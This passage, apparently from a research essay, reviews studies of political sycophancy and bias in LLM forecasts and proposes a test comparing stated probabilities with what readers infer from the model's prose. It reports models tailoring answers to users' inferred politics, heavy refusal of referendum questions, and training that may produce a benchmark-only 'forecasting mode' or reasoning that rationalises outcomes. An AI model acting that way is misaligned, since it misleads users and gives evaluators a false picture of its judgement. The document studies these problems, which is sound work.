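A model may also give different users different answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed only how the person asking introduced themselves. On the 500 questions that most divided the US parties, this is how often each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans:

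| Introduction | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

These were mostly questions of opinion, so the results don't prove that the models would change their account of the facts. If the models did, an ordinary forecasting test would miss it, because the tester doesn't mention politics.

Leaving politics out doesn't make the question neutral, either. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. When asked who the questioner was likely to be, the models answered a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. A forecasting question with a deadline and a page of resolution criteria probably also suggests that someone like that is asking.

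This can happen without users stating their party. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT adapted its answers to political views it inferred from a user's saved instructions and memory, even when the new questions were about other subjects.

### Does skill at forecasting carry over?

A model might forecast inflation accurately and still be unreliable on history. Its training text contains decades of price figures, from which it could learn how inflation usually behaves. But its answer on whether the New Deal shortened the Great Depression may come from whichever historians wrote the most about it. If that answer is wrong, no future figure will expose the mistake, because a tester cannot turn the claim into a forecast.

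*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme for safety researchers, examined whether different kinds of good judgement go together. It defines truth-seeking as a model's ability to question its own beliefs through reasoning, and lists seven ways to fail at it:

- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail
- favouring answers that nobody will find offensive over those that the evidence supports
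- repeating common wisdom instead of thinking about the problem
- confirmation bias, which the researchers measured with the Martingale Score
- reasoning that bends towards the user's opinion
- holding beliefs that are inconsistent with one another
- writing so vaguely that nothing could prove the answer wrong

The researchers found promising measures for all but the last. They then trained models to do better on one measure and tested them on others. About half the time, the training had no effect on the other measure or made it worse. None of the training in these comparisons improved accuracy on forecasting questions.

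They also found zero correlation between accuracy in forecasting and accuracy in reviewing academic papers. Each data point was a system prompt, with results averaged over about ten models, so the study shows that prompts which improved forecasting did not tend to improve reviewing. It doesn't show whether the models that forecast best were also the best reviewers, which makes it weaker evidence against relying on forecasts than it first appears.

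The prompts also made little difference to forecasting. Average Brier scores ranged only from 0.215 to 0.235 across prompts, compared with 0.20 to 0.27 across models, and a correlation is hard to detect when one variable barely changes. Any errors in the answer key for the reviews would make it even harder to detect. The researchers describe the fellowship study as setting the stage for further research and say that nobody should treat it as conclusive.

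### Two pictures of the same models' politics

How a tester asks about politics can change the result even when the subject is much the same. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with their votes on real Swiss referendums. He gave 66 models Smartvote, a set of 75 policy questions that voters use to find like-minded candidates, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. He then asked nine leading models to vote "yes" or "no" on 48 national proposals that went to voters between March 2021 and March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the main set of referendum questions, which left eight models.

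The eight models generally agreed most with the left and least with the right on the questionnaire, but on the referendums the majority agreed most with centre and centre-right parties. Their average agreement with the Social Democrats was four percentage points higher than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

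Some of the change may come from a tendency to answer "no". Grok voted "yes" on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler counts 23 progressive proposals and 17 conservative ones. A model that rejected everything would side with conservatives 23 times and progressives 17 times, so it would look conservative even if it had no political leaning. A forecasting test has the same problem if "yes" favours one party more often than the other.

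Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but are less likely to endorse a specific law when its drawbacks are apparent. This fits his design poorly, because the questionnaire prompts included arguments for and against each policy, while the main referendum prompts contained only a short summary. The questionnaire also allowed four answers and the referendums only two. He argues that this difference could lower agreement overall but could not reverse its direction.

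The study measured votes, which express preferences about what should happen and so can't be accurate or inaccurate as forecasts can. GPT-5.4 did vote with the majority on 98% of the proposals, but it may have remembered some of the results. The study is still a reason not to generalise from one kind of question. If a model's politics can look different on a questionnaire and a ballot, a model with no political lean in its forecasts might still have one in its essays.

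### What happens when developers train on the score

Developers will probably train models on any forecasting score that customers care about. This could improve a model's general judgement. It could also produce a separate forecasting mode, in which the model gives careful probabilities when asked for them but otherwise answers as before.

Training on a proper scoring rule improves forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with several such rules on 965 new questions. All the trained models had better Brier scores than the original model, and the one trained on the Brier score had the best.

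In the fellowship study, training on the Brier score improved both calibration and discrimination. It also reduced one of the seven failures, the tendency to favour acceptable answers. The study's example is a request to design a sport in which men and women would perform equally well on average. Answering it requires naming physical differences between the sexes, which a model may leave out to avoid offence. Perhaps the training helped because tact does not improve a forecast's score. However, an AI judge scored the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with human ratings on questions of this kind (about 0.6).

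In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 forecasting questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. The model's calibration also improved on three tests of general knowledge and scientific reasoning unrelated to forecasting.

When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, its calibration suffered. When they used only the Brier score, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of the questions. Rewarding both reduced that share to 4%. They tested only short answers with a stated probability and left out longer written forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them, so their results don't show whether the model's ordinary prose improved.

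Other evidence suggests that the benefits may not reach ordinary prose. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence in its answers. Its calibration error on school mathematics problems fell from 0.75 to 0.04, with smaller gains in subjects it had not trained on, such as law and medicine. But the training didn't reliably help the model judge which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on both tasks produced broader gains.

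Choosing between two questions and stating a confidence are very similar tasks. If getting better at one doesn't reliably make a model better at the other, a developer can't assume that improvement in numerical forecasts will carry over to conversation. The result also suggests training the model on its prose as well as its numbers.

A good forecast may come with an unreliable explanation. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to produce reasoning that rationalises the outcome. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) says that prolonged training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, and treats such extremes as a likely sign that the model is not really reasoning.

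### Comparing a model's forecasts with its prose

A tester could distinguish general improvement from a separate forecasting mode by checking what readers learn from the model's ordinary answers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) supplies the basic idea, by defining a text as calibrated if its readers can use it to make calibrated forecasts. For contested questions, the test could work like this:

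1. Ask the model for the probability of a contested event, in a conversation of its own. Call the answer p.
2. In new conversations, ask about the same event as an ordinary user would, without requesting a number. For example, "Is this tariff going to push inflation over 3% next year?" Include one user who mentions being a Democrat, one who mentions being a Republican, and one who mentions no politics.
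3. Remove any reference to the user's politics and show the answers to readers from both parties. Ask what probability each answer seems to give the event, and call the average r.
4. Once the event resolves, score both p and r.

As before, c is +1 if "yes" favours the left and −1 if it favours the right. The two leans are then related by

Lean of the prose = lean of the forecasts + mean of c(r − p)

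If a model's forecasts have no lean, but its prose gives readers probabilities that are on average eight percentage points more favourable to the left, the prose leans left by 0.08. The tester can calculate this difference without waiting for outcomes.

Running the test before and after training would show what the training had changed. These invented results illustrate the two possibilities:

| | Before training | After training: general improvement | After training: separate forecasting mode |
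|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the forecasts | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Brier score of the prose, as readers understand it | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Average gap between answers to Democrats and Republicans | 20 points | 8 points | 20 points |

A forecasting benchmark would report the same success in both cases.

Readers should say what probability the text implies, not give their own forecast, because a Republican's forecast would partly reflect Republican expectations. Terranova and colleagues similarly asked readers how likely the AI seemed to think its answer was. The tester should also report how much readers disagree. If half take an answer to mean 20% and half take it to mean 80%, the average is 50%, which no reader took it to mean. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents the confidence in a text as a spread of probabilities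 instead of a single one.

Like a comparison of two models, the test would need only about 70 independent questions to detect an average gap of five points, if the gap has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a different group of ten readers judges each answer, and their readings have a standard deviation of 20 points, their disagreement raises the number of questions only to about 83.

Researchers have already tried most parts of this test separately. Tao and colleagues and Terranova and colleagues compared prose with stated numbers, but on factual questions with known answers. Törnberg and Schimmel varied the user's politics on survey questions. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the effect of a user's political label from the effect of an opinion the user states. A tester could do the same by adding more versions of the user.

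*Poli-Bias* (2026) comes close to the blind reading. It kept the facts of an international conflict the same, varied the user's nationality, and had a judge who could not see the nationality compare the answers. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), real users rated how closely a model's explanations of ten subjects, including inflation, trade and taxes, matched their own politics. No published study seems to have combined these methods and applied them to events that were still undecided.

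The fellowship researchers tried a related method to measure vagueness, the seventh failure on their list. They checked whether a model's answer helped another AI model predict relevant facts from the web. The attempt failed because different predicting models gave conflicting results. The models may have been responding to accidental associations between words. Human readers who state a probability should avoid that particular problem, though they cost more.

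The first three steps of the test also work for claims about the past. A tester could ask the model for the probability that the New Deal shortened the Great Depression, then compare it with the probability readers infer from the model's answers to Democrats and Republicans. Nobody could score the model's estimate, but if readers inferred 80% from the answer to a Democrat and 40% from the answer to a Republican, at least one of those answers would not match it.
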